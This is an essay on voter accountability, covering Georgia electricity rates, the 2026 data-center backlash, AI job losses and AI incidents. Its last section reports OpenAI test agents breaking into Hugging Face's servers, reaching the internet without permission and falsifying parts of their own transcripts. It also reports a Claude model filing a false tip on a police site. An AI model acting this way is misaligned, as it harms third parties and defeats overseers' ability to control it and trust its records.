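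Someone also has to know which conduct prevents harm. For levees, that knowledge comes from many past floods, so judging conduct still relies on outcomes, though ones that happened to other people. For the newest AI systems there are few past disasters to learn from, so experts have to rely on tests, theory and comparisons with other technologies, and they may be wrong about which precautions matter.

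Voters can therefore judge conduct instead of outcomes in many cases, but doing so is harder. Retrospective voting was attractive because, in Fiorina's account, voters needed to know only how their own lives had gone. To judge a regulator's conduct, they have to understand the safety work or trust an auditor who does.

### Harm that leaves no later vote

Voters can control officials by removing them only if there is a later election and the officials responsible are still in office to face it. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees and planned to finish by 1978, then postponed completion to 1991 and later to 2008. When Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, the eighth president since the project began was in his final term, and voters could no longer remove any of the eight.

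The penalty also can't exceed the loss of office. Suppose an official values keeping the job at $1 million, and neglecting safety raises the chance of a disaster during the term from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. Neglect costs the official an expected $4,000, whether the disaster would kill ten people or ten million.

For ordinary harms, these weaknesses are tolerable because the public can learn by trial and error. A household that overpays for electricity for four years can vote for someone else and recover. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, voters could still remove the officials who had allowed it, and their successors might be more careful, but the deaths could not be undone. If a government used AI to make itself impossible to vote out, or if a disaster destroyed the institutions that hold elections, there would be no later vote at all. The threat of removal would also fail to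 deter officials who expected no later election. Such harms have to be controlled in advance, through rules about what officials and companies may do.

Smaller disasters can give the public a warning in time. In 2006, a year after Katrina, 64 percent of California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, and many of them lived far from the levees that most needed repair. But such warnings may fade quickly. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named hurricane protection as their top concern. The difference between the two questions exaggerates the drop, but Healy and Malhotra also found that a county's disaster damage did not significantly raise preparedness spending there.

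## Data centers, electricity bills and the US elections of 2025 and 2026

Voters can notice a higher electricity bill much more easily than a disaster that didn't happen. In November 2025, Georgia voters removed two members of the state's Public Service Commission, the five-person body that sets rates for Georgia Power, the state's main electric company. In most states the governor appoints such regulators, but Georgians elect theirs. The commission had approved six rate increases in two years that together added about $43 a month to a typical household's bill.

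Two Democrats defeated Republican incumbents by wide margins in Georgia's 2025 Public Service Commission elections. Alicia Johnson received 980,470 votes to Tim Echols's 582,400, and Peter Hubbard received 982,156 to Fitz Johnson's 578,474 (Georgia Secretary of State, *Contest Results Comparison*, 2025). No Democrat had won a statewide election for a state office in Georgia since 2006, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). The Covington News' *Democrats win Public Service Commission seats* (2025) reported that the challengers had campaigned on the rate increases and on data centers' demand for power.

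This looks like a clear example of voters holding officials accountable by removing them, because the price was public and the people who approved it were on the ballot. But that depends on whether the commissioners caused the increases and whether data centers contributed to them.

### Where the extra $43 came from

Local reporters reported each increase as the commission approved it. WNEG Radio's *GA Power’s Rate increase starts on June 1* (2023) covers the first two. WABE's *Regulators approve deal to pay for Georgia Power's new nuclear reactors* gives the cost of two new reactors at Plant Vogtle, near Augusta. The figures for January 2024 and January 2025 come from WABE's *Regulators approve Plant Vogtle rate hike for Georgia residents* and Georgia Recorder's *Georgia Power bills set to rise again Jan. 1* (2024).

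| What the increase paid for | When it began | Added to a typical monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | June 2023 | $15.94 |
| Vogtle reactors | Summer 2023 ($5.42) and spring 2024 ($8.95) | $14.37 |
| Grid, cleaner energy and customer service | January 2023 ($3.60), 2024 ($3.54) and 2025 ($5.48) | $12.62 |
| Total | | $42.93 |

Fuel therefore accounts for a bit more than a third of the total and Vogtle for a third. None of the six increases was a charge for data centers, although some of the grid spending may have served them. Expected demand from new customers made the last increase smaller. Georgia Power's lawyers said the company would collect $97 million less than planned because it now forecast rapid growth in industrial customers. Without that change, the increase would have been about $1.70 a month larger.

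People dispute how much Vogtle added to bills. The two Vogtle increases raised them by about 10 percent, but a critic writing in SaportaReport put the effect at 23.7 percent, on top of about $1,000 that each customer had already paid through an earlier surcharge. Counts that start in 2023 leave out that surcharge.

The commissioners didn't control the price of natural gas, which jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but they had some control over how much a jump would hurt customers. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power floats plan to lower customers monthly bills* (2026), Georgia Power could fix the price of only 40 percent of its gas in advance, and it has since asked for permission to raise that to 60 percent.

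Neither of the losing commissioners started the Vogtle project. Echols joined the commission in 2011, and Governor Brian Kemp appointed Fitz Johnson in 2021. By December 2023, the only member who had been there in 2009 was Lauren "Bubba" McDonald (Capitol Beat, *Georgia PSC approves agreement on Plant Vogtle costs*, 2023), who was not on the ballot in 2025. But in December 2023 the commission voted unanimously to charge customers for $7.56 billion of the remaining costs. The reactors were nearly finished, so it was too late to decide whether to build them, but the commissioners could still decide how to split the remaining costs between customers and the company's shareholders.

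The strongest case against the two commissioners concerns the other increases. The commission approved the rate plan for 2023 to 2025 four to one, with only McDonald opposed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2024). Voters thus removed two people who had agreed to pass costs on to them but had caused only some of those costs.

Comparisons with the rest of the country don't settle how badly the commission had done. In a document filed with the commission, Georgia Power said its 2023 residential price was 12 percent below the national average for investor-owned utilities and about 2 percent above its Southeastern peers. The average household bill in Georgia that year was about $5 higher than the national average, but a household that uses more electricity can pay less per unit and still get a bigger bill. These figures predate three of the six increases.

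The timing of the defeat is surprising because Bartels found that voters respond mostly to the election year, and 2025 was fairly calm for rates. Electricity prices across the state rose only 0.5 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, according to Axios' *Georgia electricity costs rise amid data center boom* (2025), and in July the commission agreed to freeze Georgia Power's base rates for three years. Either voters remembered 2023 and 2024, or they were reacting to that summer's bills, which doubled or tripled for some customers after record heat in July. The second explanation reflects less well on voters' judgment, because commissioners don't control the weather.

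Party politics may explain a lot of the margin. Turnout was only 30 percent of that in the previous year's presidential election, and Democrats also won the governorships of New Jersey and Virginia that day. Georgia had no other statewide contest for comparison. In New Jersey, where a Democrat was already governor, CBS News (2025) found that people who called electricity a major problem voted for the Republican. That fits the idea that voters blame whichever party runs the state, though some of these people were probably Republicans repeating their candidate's complaint.

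### What the commission did next

The two defeated commissioners stayed in office until the end of the year. In December 2025, with Echols still voting, the commission approved about 10,000 megawatts of new generating capacity, roughly the capacity of ten nuclear reactors. Most of it will serve data centers, and by some estimates it could cost $60 billion. In Barro's model, officials exploit their office in a final term because they no longer face re-election. Nothing suggests that Echols was self-serving, but voters had no way to punish him for a vote cast after the election.

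The commission said that payments from data centers would keep the average household's bill $8.50 a month lower than it would otherwise be. Critics doubt this. Jennifer Whitfield, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, objected that Georgia Power had proposed letting new data centers avoid some of the costs they create, leaving other customers to pay them. Georgia Power denied that households were paying for data centers.

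In February 2026 Georgia Power proposed to cut the typical bill by $1.32 a month. The company's *Georgia PSC approves plan to lower overall rates* reports that the cut grew to $4.04 after negotiations with the commission's staff. Inside Climate News' *Georgia Power Rates Dip, But the Savings Aren't Likely to Last* attributes the cut largely to cheaper fuel. The staff also shrank the charge for storm repairs, partly by using federal tax credits that will last only about two years. The new commissioners may therefore get credit for a fall in gas prices, much as their predecessors took the blame for a rise. The election may still have had some influence, since Liz Coyle, a consumer advocate, thought the company and the commission knew a large increase would look terrible.

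### What drives electricity prices

Data centers do not necessarily raise electricity prices. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, by Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, examines state-level prices. The study was done at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government-funded research center, which worked with the consulting firm Brattle. From 2019 to 2024, inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where demand grew fastest and generally rose in states where it shrank. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, this was one of the most stable relationships in the statistical analysis.

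Osaka reports in *There's a reason electricity prices are rising. And it's not data centers* that demand in North Dakota rose by almost 40 percent, partly because of data centers, while the inflation-adjusted price fell by about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. In Virginia, demand rose by 14 percent and the price fell by 1 cent. In California, demand shrank slightly and the price rose by more than 6 cents. Wildfire costs accounted for about 40 percent of that increase.

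Most of an electric system's costs, such as poles and wires, barely depend on how much power people use. Suppose a utility has $900 million a year in fixed costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour has to cover 9 cents of those costs. If a data center buys another 1 billion and the utility can supply it with existing equipment, the figure drops to 8.2 cents. If the utility has to spend an extra $150 million a year on new power plants and lines, the figure rises to 9.5 cents. The data center lowers other customers' bills only if it adds less than $90 million a year in costs or pays for the excess itself.

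These comparisons between states don't prove that demand lowered prices. Companies may build where power is already cheap, and high prices can shrink demand, as when Californians install solar panels on their roofs. *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, reported that having many data centers didn't seem to change the conclusion, but warned that the past might be a poor guide to the future, citing PJM.

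PJM runs the electric grid for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. It holds auctions in which power plant owners promise to have their plants available in a future year, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. When PJM expects more demand, the auction price rises for every plant, including those built decades ago. Customers can therefore pay more because of data centers that haven't been built yet.

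PJM's independent monitor estimates that data centers accounted for $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9 percent, of the wholesale price of power from January through July 2026 (Utility Dive, 2026). A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9.40 more if its utility passed on the full amount. The estimate excludes any effect on the price of the electricity itself or on the cost of transmission lines. Over four auctions, actual and forecast data centers added $29.4 billion, which BTW Media puts at 46 percent of the total. They added $6.5 billion to one auction in December 2025, including $6.2 billion for data centers not yet built.

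Not all of PJM's increase comes from data centers. The market monitor's own *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (Monitoring Analytics, 2026) shows total wholesale costs rising 54 percent in one year, to $67 billion, while customers' electricity use rose about 3 percent. But the monitor's estimates are better evidence about 2026 than a study of prices up to 2024, because PJM's capacity was much scarcer by 2026.

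The belief that data centers raise bills was therefore poorly supported in Georgia in 2025 but well supported in Ohio in 2026. Ohio is in PJM, while Georgia is not, and Georgia's commission could require data centers to cover the costs of serving them. Texas, which also elected a new governor in 2026, has a separate grid, so PJM's figures don't apply to bills there.

### What voters decided in November 2026

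In the midterm elections on November 3, 2026, Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 54 Senate seats, which The New Republic called the party's biggest congressional landslide in half a century. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to halt data center construction. In Ohio, Senator Jon Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, 45.1 percent to 50 percent. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that one of Brown's advertisements called Husted "the face of data centers".

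Voters also decided local measures about data centers. The most careful count is by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Its article *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 local measures had results that favored limits. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and defeated 13 measures that would have helped data centers or expressed support for them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large developments. Six earlier votes in 2026 had also favored limits. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin), however, described all 41 local measures as attempts to restrict construction, and a consulting firm counted 44 approved restrictions.

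The results clearly favor restricting data centers, but it is wrong to say that 40 restrictions passed. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory, and just five of the approved measures were complete bans. Many of the others apply only to data centers above a certain size, often 25 megawatts.

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists all of them, along with four recalls of local officials that Ballotpedia's count excludes. Ohio voters did three different things in these elections.

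| What the vote did | Ohio example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Punished a record | Recall of three Piqua commissioners | At least 70% for removing each |
| Punished a record | Recall of Urbana's mayor | 73% for removal |
| Chose a future policy | Ban on data centers over 25 megawatts in Trenton | 80% in favor |
| Chose a future policy | Ban on data centers over 25 megawatts in Piqua | 67% in favor |
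| Rejected a local site | Rezoning of more than 500 acres in Wilmington | At least 79% against each of four changes |
| Rejected a local site | Agreement with the developer EdgeConneX in Ashville | 82% against |

Only the recalls were retrospective voting. They were the clearest cases of it in these elections because each ballot named one official, the dispute was about that official's support for data centers, and there was no rival candidate whose other policies might have explained the vote.

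People who vote on a ban don't need to know who approved the last project or whether gas prices were bad luck, but they do have to predict what the ban will do. This is prospective voting, which is harder. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce, for example, warned that communities would lose jobs and tax revenue. A yes-or-no question also doesn't show what people would choose if they had more options. In Perry, Ohio, 87 percent approved a measure that requires developers who want tax incentives to post a bond backing their promises about jobs and revenue. No ban in Ohio won as large a share of the vote, which suggests that some opponents of data centers might accept them on better terms, though Perry is only one village.

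Someone who thinks the country needs more data centers can still sensibly reject a particular site, since neighbors bear the noise while the benefits go elsewhere. Such a vote is weak evidence of whether the officials who approved the site were incompetent. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that state law often protects projects that already have their approvals, and WVXU expected most projects with permits to go ahead. Piqua's voters could therefore remove officials who supported data centers more easily than they could reverse those officials' decisions.

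### Did data centers change who won?

In an NBC News exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. These figures may overstate the effect of data centers on votes, because people can call any number of issues major and may name one that only confirms a choice they had already made. CBS News also found strong opposition to data centers, but its *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new one nearby and still voted Republican.

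Husted lost Ohio by 4.9 points. If 23 percent of Ohio voters considered data centers crucial, as in the national poll, about 11 percent of those voters would have had to switch from Husted to Brown because of data centers to change the result. That is possible, but the exit poll can't show whether it happened.

*The Economist* made the best attempt to measure an effect on voting, in an analysis that the Hindustan Times published as *Data centres are turning Trump voters into Democrats*. It matched almost 150,000 survey respondents with their nearest data center and used a model to allow for demographic differences. Until May 2026, people within 2 kilometers of a data center planned to vote much like similar people elsewhere. Support for Democrats then rose from 54 to 61 percent among those nearby, but only from 53 to 55 percent nationally. About 17 percent of nearby Trump voters said they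 would now support a Democrat, compared with 6 percent elsewhere.

The similarity before May works a little like a placebo test. It suggests that people near data centers were not already drifting toward the Democrats faster than everyone else. But few Americans live that close to one, so the sample may be small. If 1,000 nearby people answered before May and 1,000 afterward, the margin of error on the 7-point rise would be about 4 points. Respondents were also describing their intentions months before they voted.

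Electricity bills can't easily explain this result, because a household 1 kilometer from a data center usually pays the same rates as one 20 kilometers away. If the effect is real, it probably comes from noise, construction, water or local campaigning, which can turn people against an incumbent.

The effect is also too local to explain a statewide defeat. If 3 percent of a state's voters lived within 2 kilometers of a data center and the Democrats gained an extra 5 points among them, that would add only 0.15 points to the party's statewide share. For data centers to have caused Husted's defeat, they would have had to influence voters who lived farther away.

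Developers choose data center sites for cheap land, power lines and cooperative officials, not at random. Places with those things may react differently to a national swing, even if people there had previously planned to vote much like everyone else.

Researchers could check this by running the same comparison on the 2018 midterms, using places that had no data center or proposal until later. If those places also swung further toward the Democrats in 2018, something other than data centers probably caused the swing.

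In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, which the researchers described in The Conversation (2026), 65 percent opposed data centers in their communities, as did 52 percent of Republicans. Opponents favored the Democratic House candidate by 48 to 25 percent, and opposition was still associated with support for Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But people often take their opinions from politicians they already like. Trump praised data centers all year and many Democrats attacked them, so some voters may have turned against data centers because they had turned against Trump.

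When the survey asked people why they objected, only 10 percent mentioned utility costs, while 28 percent mentioned the environment and 15 percent their quality of life. Most opponents would therefore still have reasons to object even if economists proved that data centers lower bills.

The national swing toward Democrats could also explain these results. By November 5, Democrats had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, and Republicans had not gained seats in any chamber. Husted and Abbott might have lost in such a year even if they had never mentioned data centers. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, called the election a referendum on Trump and the economy, and dismissed other readings as "wish-casting". His group has a stake in that view, as anti-data-center campaigners do in theirs.

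The most striking local upset is ambiguous too. Representative Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey won by 17 points in 2024 and lost to Zack Mullock by 3 in 2026, after supporting a data center in the district and then backing away from it. Mullock did best in the county where the data center is being built, but his vote share there doesn't show how far the county moved. Mullock wasn't sure how much the issue had mattered, and said voters most often asked whether he would be a decent human being.

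Republicans most likely lost some votes because of data centers, especially among people who live near one, but most of their defeats would probably have happened anyway. Nobody has good enough evidence to be more precise.

### Had the losers made the decisions voters disliked?

In 2025 Governor Abbott said Texas would be the "epicenter" of AI development, and the state courted the industry. Months before the election, Abbott announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centers. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that some permits were still being issued, and the state shut down its automatic permit system. Hinojosa told voters that the pause existed "in name only".

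Achen and Bartels think a sensible voter would judge an incumbent's whole term if the incumbent's ability doesn't change. Such a voter had good reason to discount Abbott's reversal because he made it under pressure, though someone who looked only at his most recent policy might have forgiven him. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thought an earlier and tougher stand would have helped Abbott, though probably not enough to win.

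Either reaction would give the next governor a bad incentive. If voters forgive late reversals, officials can ignore public opinion until the election approaches. If voters never forgive them, an official who has made an unpopular decision gains nothing by correcting it. Voters could avoid both problems by giving partial credit, more for an early correction than for a late one, but they can't express that with a single vote.

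Husted's responsibility is harder to establish. He was Ohio's lieutenant governor for six years before joining the Senate in 2025. The League of Conservation Voters, which opposed him, pointed to his votes for tax breaks for data center developers, and Brown's campaign called him the "chief reason Ohio has so many data centers." Senators may share the blame for tax breaks, but they don't set Ohio's electricity rates or run PJM's auctions, and voters angry about the $9.40 could not vote on PJM's managers.

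The public could not vote on the companies either, but the companies reacted. On November 5, two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure for its data centers. Nobody at OpenAI had lost a job, so the company probably feared what newly elected governors and legislators would do. Customers will find it hard to check whether OpenAI keeps the promise if utilities treat the relevant figures as confidential. Georgia's main utility has classified its forecasts of the revenue and costs from new large customers as trade secrets.

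## Tracing job losses and AI incidents to their causes

Customers angry about electricity prices can see those prices, but job losses from AI are harder to judge because nobody can observe how many people employers would have hired without AI. Researchers have to estimate that number, and they disagree. An AI system that breaks into a computer or sends the police a false tip usually leaves a record that investigators can read, though the company running the system may be the only one that has it.

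### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most prominent evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from a study of American payroll records by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University. They compared employment before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 across occupations with different "exposure", roughly how much of the work AI can do. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 percent in relative terms, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). A review from November, *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026), gives 13 percent, probably from another version of the study, and adds that employment was more stable among older workers in the same occupations.

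A relative decline of 16 percent measures how far employment in one group has fallen behind another, not the share of jobs that disappeared. Suppose the number of young people in exposed occupations falls from 100 to 88 while the number in other occupations rises from 100 to 105. The first group is 16 percent smaller than it would have been had it grown at the same rate as the second, but it has lost only 12 percent of its jobs.

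Like a comparison between governors, this one removes only the shocks that affected both groups equally. Higher interest rates, for example, may have hurt software companies more than hospitals. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises a more basic objection in its title. If the decline began before ChatGPT, something else must have started it, although AI could still have made it worse.

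Other data show no overall decline. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* reports that Chandar (2025) found no systematic difference in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Johnston and Makridis (2025) found that employment and total wages rose on average in more exposed sectors and fell where AI replaced workers more directly.

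A household survey can easily miss a change in a small group. If it reached about 300 young workers in the most exposed occupations each year, the margin of error on the year-to-year change would be about 16 percent, so the survey might not detect a decline as large as the one in the payroll records. Payroll records cover many more workers, but only at employers whose records the researchers have.

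The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes studies of Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and overall employment, and others that found losses among young workers in jobs exposed to AI. These findings can all be true. If those young workers make up 2 percent of a country's workforce, a 16 percent fall in their employment removes about 0.3 percent of all jobs, which is too small to stand out from the ordinary ups and downs in total employment.

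Evidence about narrow kinds of work is more convincing because fewer other causes could explain the changes. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online freelance marketplace fell by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. Demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24 percent. Some people have therefore probably already lost work because of AI, but nobody can yet say with confidence how much of the decline among young employees it explains.

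Voters may not notice jobs lost to slower hiring. One study found that British firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions. A layoff has a date and an employer, but an applicant who never hears back can't tell whether the reason was AI, a weak economy or a stronger candidate.

### Call centers

Call centers seem to offer a clearer case, because chatbots are good at answering customers' questions. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that major American companies cut thousands of support jobs at home while AI was changing customer service. But over a longer period, from 2016 to 2025, employment in Philippine call centers nearly doubled, to 2 million.

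The timing makes AI a plausible cause of the American cuts but doesn't show how many it caused. That depends on how many jobs there would have been without AI. Suppose a company's support staff falls from 1,000 to 950 after it introduces a chatbot. If the staff would otherwise have grown to 1,030, the chatbot reduced it by 80. If it would have shrunk to 950 anyway because customers were moving to websites and apps, the chatbot had no effect on its size.

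Experiments inside companies don't settle the matter either. Fortune (2026) describes a 2023 study, led by Brynjolfsson, of more than 5,000 customer support agents. An AI assistant raised the number of problems they handled per hour by 14 percent on average. If the number of problems stays the same, companies need about 12 percent fewer hours of work. But the lower cost might lead companies to offer more support, and if they handle 14 percent more problems, they need as many hours as before.

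AI may also be moving call center jobs between countries, which could explain some of the growth in the Philippines. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that employers can trade labor across borders more easily when AI helps with language. Brynjolfsson found a similar effect years ago on eBay, where automatic translation of listings increased exports by 17.5 percent.

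An American worker whose job moves to Manila may have lost it to both AI and foreign competition. If the employer needed both AI translation and cheaper workers abroad to move the job, the blame can't be correctly divided into percentages.

Employers know more than economists about why they cut jobs, but they have reasons to misstate it. A company that has lost customers or hired too many people may tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. One that fears public anger may blame the economy for cuts it made because of AI. Even an honest manager may have cut jobs because of what they wrongly expected AI to do, rather than what it had done. This may be why a few companies dismissed call center workers and rehired them soon afterward.

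### Blaming foreigners for automation

Workers may also blame the effects of automation on something else. The political scientist Nicole Wu analyzed a 2016 national survey of American voters and found that people whose jobs were at higher risk from automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want limits on immigration. This was true even after Wu accounted for the usual explanations of such attitudes. Wu concluded that these workers were blaming foreigners for harm that came partly from machines.

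The pattern fits that explanation, but the survey couldn't show what had harmed any particular worker. People who blamed foreign workers for lost jobs might be expected to want the government to discourage outsourcing, but in one version of the analysis, workers at higher risk were not clearly more likely to want this.

A later experiment, reported in Wu's (2023) *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, points to a different explanation. Wu starts from a decade of surveys showing that Americans liked technology even while they worried about losing jobs to it. People in the experiment responded to the threat of automation by supporting policies against outsiders, which they thought would improve wages and job prospects at home. They need not have mistaken the cause of the threat. Someone who likes technology but fears for a job may look for protection elsewhere, much as a farmer might want relief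 money after a drought without believing that the government caused the drought.

The distinction matters because information can correct only a mistake about causes. In three experiments, Baobao Zhang gave people information about workplace automation. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2019), the information neither reduced their opposition to globalization nor increased their support for policies to prepare workers for technological change. The information in a short experiment may be too weak to change people's views, but the result is what Wu's later explanation predicts.

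Americans may be less willing than before to give technology the benefit of the doubt. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 17 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42 percent expected a negative one. People who dislike AI could blame it for jobs that disappeared for other reasons. A president who promoted AI might then lose votes over an ordinary recession, while one who raised tariffs might escape blame for the resulting job losses.

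### How OpenAI's agents became suspects

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, raised a much narrower question than a decline in employment does, namely who had entered the company's computers. The intruders turned out to be AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks. The table draws on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26.

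| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent had reached the internet and used a message board without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI's security staff | An internal service had failed, but those leading the response did not know about the message board |
| July 16 | Readers of Hugging Face's disclosure | An AI system had broken in, but nobody knew which model it used |
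| July 20 | OpenAI | Its own agents had done it |
| July 21 | The public | OpenAI announced its involvement |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reconstructed it from more than 17,000 logged events. It could tell what the intruder had done but not who was responsible for it, so it reported the matter to law enforcement without a suspect. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover on July 20 that the agents were its own, nine days after they first got into Hugging Face's servers. If OpenAI had not investigated and disclosed this, Hugging Face might have kept looking for a human hacker with a powerful AI model.

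OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine its records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the six days they spent on OpenAI's premises between late July and mid-August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

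Economists have no comparable records for a decline in hiring. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts, most of which had small gaps, captured a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. OpenAI had initially said that the agents wanted to steal solutions to their test, The Decoder reported, but the investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

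But agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently as trials. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### What the investigators were not asked

*Brief independent investigation* provides strong evidence about the agents but much weaker evidence about the people in charge of them. OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, which left out the warning sign in late May. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and how training had produced the behavior. Readers would need to know about these to judge whether OpenAI's managers had been careless.

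The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the text, but Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from exceptions they mark, nothing important to their conclusions was lost. They stand by those conclusions, but say they worried that such a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. Investigators who depend on a company's goodwill for future access are poorly placed to judge that company.

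State officials can investigate AI companies without being invited. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes 15 states' demand for information from the company. California served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued on November 16. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the office of Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given how OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous.

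If OpenAI had clear warnings, the break-in is evidence of carelessness, but if nobody could have expected it, it was largely bad luck and the public can learn little from it about the company's management. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were the company's own reports rather than confirmed attacks, but so many of them would make it hard for OpenAI to call a later loss of control a complete surprise.

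The observation in late May is harder to weigh because hindsight can make a weak signal seem clear. A fair judgment would require knowing how many similar observations by OpenAI's staff came to nothing, and why this one didn't reach the people who led the response on July 5. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the latter.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This comparison excuses OpenAI only if the other companies are careful. Pusateri also pointed to detailed reports OpenAI had published, while the complaint alleges that the true extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been open enough.

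No court has ruled yet on the suit, in which California is asking a judge to order changes, take away profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $200,000 for each defendant, so the profits and the ordered changes matter far more. The suit names two OpenAI organizations and leaves room for 100 unnamed defendants, so California could win without anyone learning which manager made the mistake.

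A court can order OpenAI to hand over records of its tests, but nobody has a list of the people employers would have hired if AI did not exist. OpenAI's records can show what the agents did and who knew about it. The court would still have to judge a hypothetical, which is whether a careful company would have prevented the attack.

### A false tip that nobody noticed

On the night of July 18, while OpenAI's agents were still loose in its own systems, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone matching the description near a street named on the page, but the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them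 out. It had prohibited the model from logging in or entering personal data, but not from submitting forms.

The tip was marked as spam, and no homicide investigator received it. Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, 72 days after it happened, and told the police on October 7, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police then found the entry in their own records, Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. They called the delay "unacceptable".

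The false tip took longer to trace than the break-in, partly because it did far less harm. Hugging Face noticed the intruder because it was taking over servers and stealing credentials. In Philadelphia, nobody had a reason to investigate another piece of spam, and the model had left the fields for a name and contact details blank. The police had the tip all along, but only Anthropic could connect it to an AI system.

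Anthropic's other discoveries also depended on its decision to search. It began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found models that had reached outside systems as early as April. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* gives the scale of the search in its title. A fourth incident, from January, became public only in September, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents.

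Those four incidents happened in tests that an outside firm built. A setup mistake connected the models to the internet, although they had been told they were offline. Responsibility may therefore lie with the firm, with Anthropic for not checking its work, or with both. The public would not know about the incidents if Anthropic had not read its transcripts. A company that searches thoroughly for incidents can therefore look worse than one that never searches, and near misses raise the same problem.

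### Whom people hold responsible

YouGov asked the British public who bears the most responsibility when AI systems gain unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during testing. A majority, 56 percent, chose the company that built and deployed the system. Another 14 percent chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8 percent chose government or regulators, and 7 percent chose the company whose systems the AI had entered. The remaining 14 percent didn't know.

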